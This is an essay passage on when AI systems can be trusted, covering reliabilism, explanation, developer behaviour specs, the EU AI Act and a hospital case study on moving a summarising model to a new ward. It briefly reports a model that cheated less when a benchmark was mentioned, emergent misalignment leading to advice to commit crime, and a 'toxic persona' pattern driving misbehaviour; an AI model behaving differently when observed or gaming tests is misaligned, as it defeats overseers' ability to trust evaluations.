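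Computational reliabilists accept that it may be impossible to understand how the system works. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and they look for three kinds of evidence of reliability. The first is technical, such as accuracy and sound testing methods. The second is whether the system draws properly on established science. The third is whether its results survive debate and independent checks by other researchers.

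The third sort of evidence can show where a result doesn't carry over. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers then pointed out, without needing to look inside the system, that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients. The team using the system advised caution for those patients.

Transparency may not justify trust, because the tool that explains a system may itself be wrong or biased. That tool may need a second tool to explain it, and the second may need a third. Even an accurate explanation may not show whether the system's output is correct. Someone can know that a program called a mole cancerous because it was large and asymmetrical without knowing whether the mole is cancerous.

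Reliabilism has trouble with rare and serious failures. A diagnostic program can be reliable overall and still fail to detect a patient's cancer. Durán and Pozzi also worry that people rarely have all the relevant evidence of reliability, so the few indicators available may influence them too much. They still think the approach has significant advantages, partly because it draws on several independent sources and actively involves people in judging the system.

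In a new setting, neither a good record nor knowledge of causes is enough by itself. A process is reliable only under some range of conditions, and a good record doesn't show where that range ends. Knowledge of causes can help find that limit. If a program estimates income largely from marital status, we should expect it to do worse in a country where marriage and income are related differently.

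The worry about endless explanations also matters less here, because we can test an explanation by checking its predictions. If an analysis shows that marital status drives the program's answer, changing only that entry should change the answer. An explanation that repeatedly passes such tests is useful even if nobody can explain the tool that produced it.

Wang and colleagues strengthened and weakened the "toxic persona" pattern in a language model, which gave much better evidence that the pattern causes misbehavior than observing it would have. But a model without that pattern could still misbehave for some other reason. A developer could use the pattern as a warning sign in a new setting, but shouldn't treat its absence as proof of safety.

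Knowing how a system was trained is sometimes more useful than looking inside it. A hospital that knew about the ink marks in the skin-lesion program's training photographs could have predicted that the program would do badly on unmarked skin. Buyers of language models usually know much less than that about how the models were trained.

### Rules, judgement and the law

Developers can also try to make models easier to predict, and some publish a description of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares clear rules with good values and judgement as ways to guide a model. Clear rules make behaviour easier to predict, violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate. But they don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm. Anthropic generally prefers to train good values and judgement,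 but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Anthropic also worries that a model may learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself before looking after the user. It could then behave worse in situations the rule doesn't cover. Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad car advice led a model to recommend crime, makes this worry more plausible, though it isn't evidence about this particular rule.

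OpenAI's Model Spec gives more prominence to a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest rules, but companies or users may change others, which are defaults. The Spec also asks models to consider what people mean by their instructions, so OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules with judgement.

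A model that obeys the rule "never state a dose" is easy to predict, but it will sometimes fail a nurse who urgently needs to know one. A model that judges when to state a dose may help the nurse, but an observer can't predict its answer without knowing how it judges. Rules are therefore most attractive where one bad answer does great harm, or where nobody has yet tested the model's judgement.

Both documents describe what the developers intend, which may differ from what their models do. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it. Yet in peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The commitment still gives outsiders a definite prediction to test and a standard to hold the company to.

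Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including when it has to stop or ask for help, while giving it no more access than an untrusted account. Separate software should enforce the limits so that the agent can't waive them. An agent without permission to send refunds won't send one in any country, whatever the agent's character. This works only for behaviour that software can block, and permission settings can't stop an agent from writing a misleading sentence.

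Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also requires some consistency from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the accuracy levels and how they measured them. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems.

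The Article sets no minimum accuracy or limit on variation, and it doesn't require a system to work outside its intended purpose. A buyer can see from the stated figures what the provider tested, but still has to find out whether the new setting is similar.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Whether a program that summarises hospital notes counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose.

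### From one ward to another

Suppose a hospital has used a language model for six months to summarise patients' notes on its cardiac ward. Senior doctors compared 3,000 summaries with the original notes and found six serious errors, such as a missing allergy. The hospital now wants to use the model on a ward for elderly patients.

| What the cardiac ward found | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The software opens the right patient's record | Yes, if both wards use the same record system |
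| The model copies blood results correctly | Mostly, if the reports have the same format |
| The model lists medicines correctly | Partly, because elderly patients often take more of them |
| The model includes what the next doctor needs | Hardly, because other facts matter, such as falls and confusion |
| Doctors notice the model's errors | No, because different doctors will check it |

The error rate on the cardiac ward was 0.2%, but the hospital shouldn't assume the new ward will have the same rate. Three of the six errors came from the 300 longest sets of notes, a rate of 1%. The other three came from the remaining 2,700, a rate of about 0.11%. On the new ward, 60% of notes are that long. If the error rate depends only on length, it should be about 0.64% there (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%).

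The team writes this prediction down and then runs the model on 1,000 old sets of notes from the new ward, without using the summaries in anyone's care. The sample includes patients with dementia, patients who have fallen and patients near the end of life, as well as notes written at night and by different professions. Small groups need extra cases, since even 300 summaries without errors for patients with dementia would not rule out an error rate of up to 1%.

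If length is the cause and the rates are right, the team should find about six errors, with about a 97% chance of finding between two and 12. If nothing changes between wards, it should find about two. Finding seven would be roughly 42 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. But three errors are too few to measure the rate for long notes accurately, so the true range is wider. Twenty errors would be a strong reason to look for another cause, such as the model ignoring notes by physiotherapists.

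The team can also test whether length causes the errors by dividing long notes into shorter parts, having the model summarise each part, and checking whether the errors become rarer. If they do, the hospital has found a possible remedy as well as an explanation. If they don't, the reason may be that patients with long notes tend to have more complicated illnesses.

Next, the model runs on current patients' notes, and doctors write their own summaries before seeing the model's. This shows how well the model handles unfinished notes and how often the doctors make serious errors themselves. If the doctors make five serious errors per 1,000 summaries, a model that makes six isn't good enough to replace their work, but it may be good enough to write a first draft.

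Doctors then start using the drafts and check every one against the notes. Reviewers later examine a sample to count the errors the doctors missed. If the doctors catch 80%, about 1.3 summaries in 1,000 will still contain a serious error, far fewer than five. The hospital has to keep measuring the share they catch, because people check less carefully once a system seems to work.

If the results hold, doctors could keep checking all the long notes and check only a random tenth of the short ones. They would do 36% fewer checks, and the number of summaries with a serious error would rise from about 1.3 to 1.6 per 1,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the doctors do with the time they save, and the hospital may reasonably decide to keep checking everything.

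The hospital should decide before each step what would make it go back to closer checking. If errors cluster among patients with dementia, doctors could go back to checking every draft for those patients while the rest of the ward carries on. If the supplier replaces the model, the team should first run the new version on the 1,000 old sets of notes, then have doctors check every draft again until they know where it fails.
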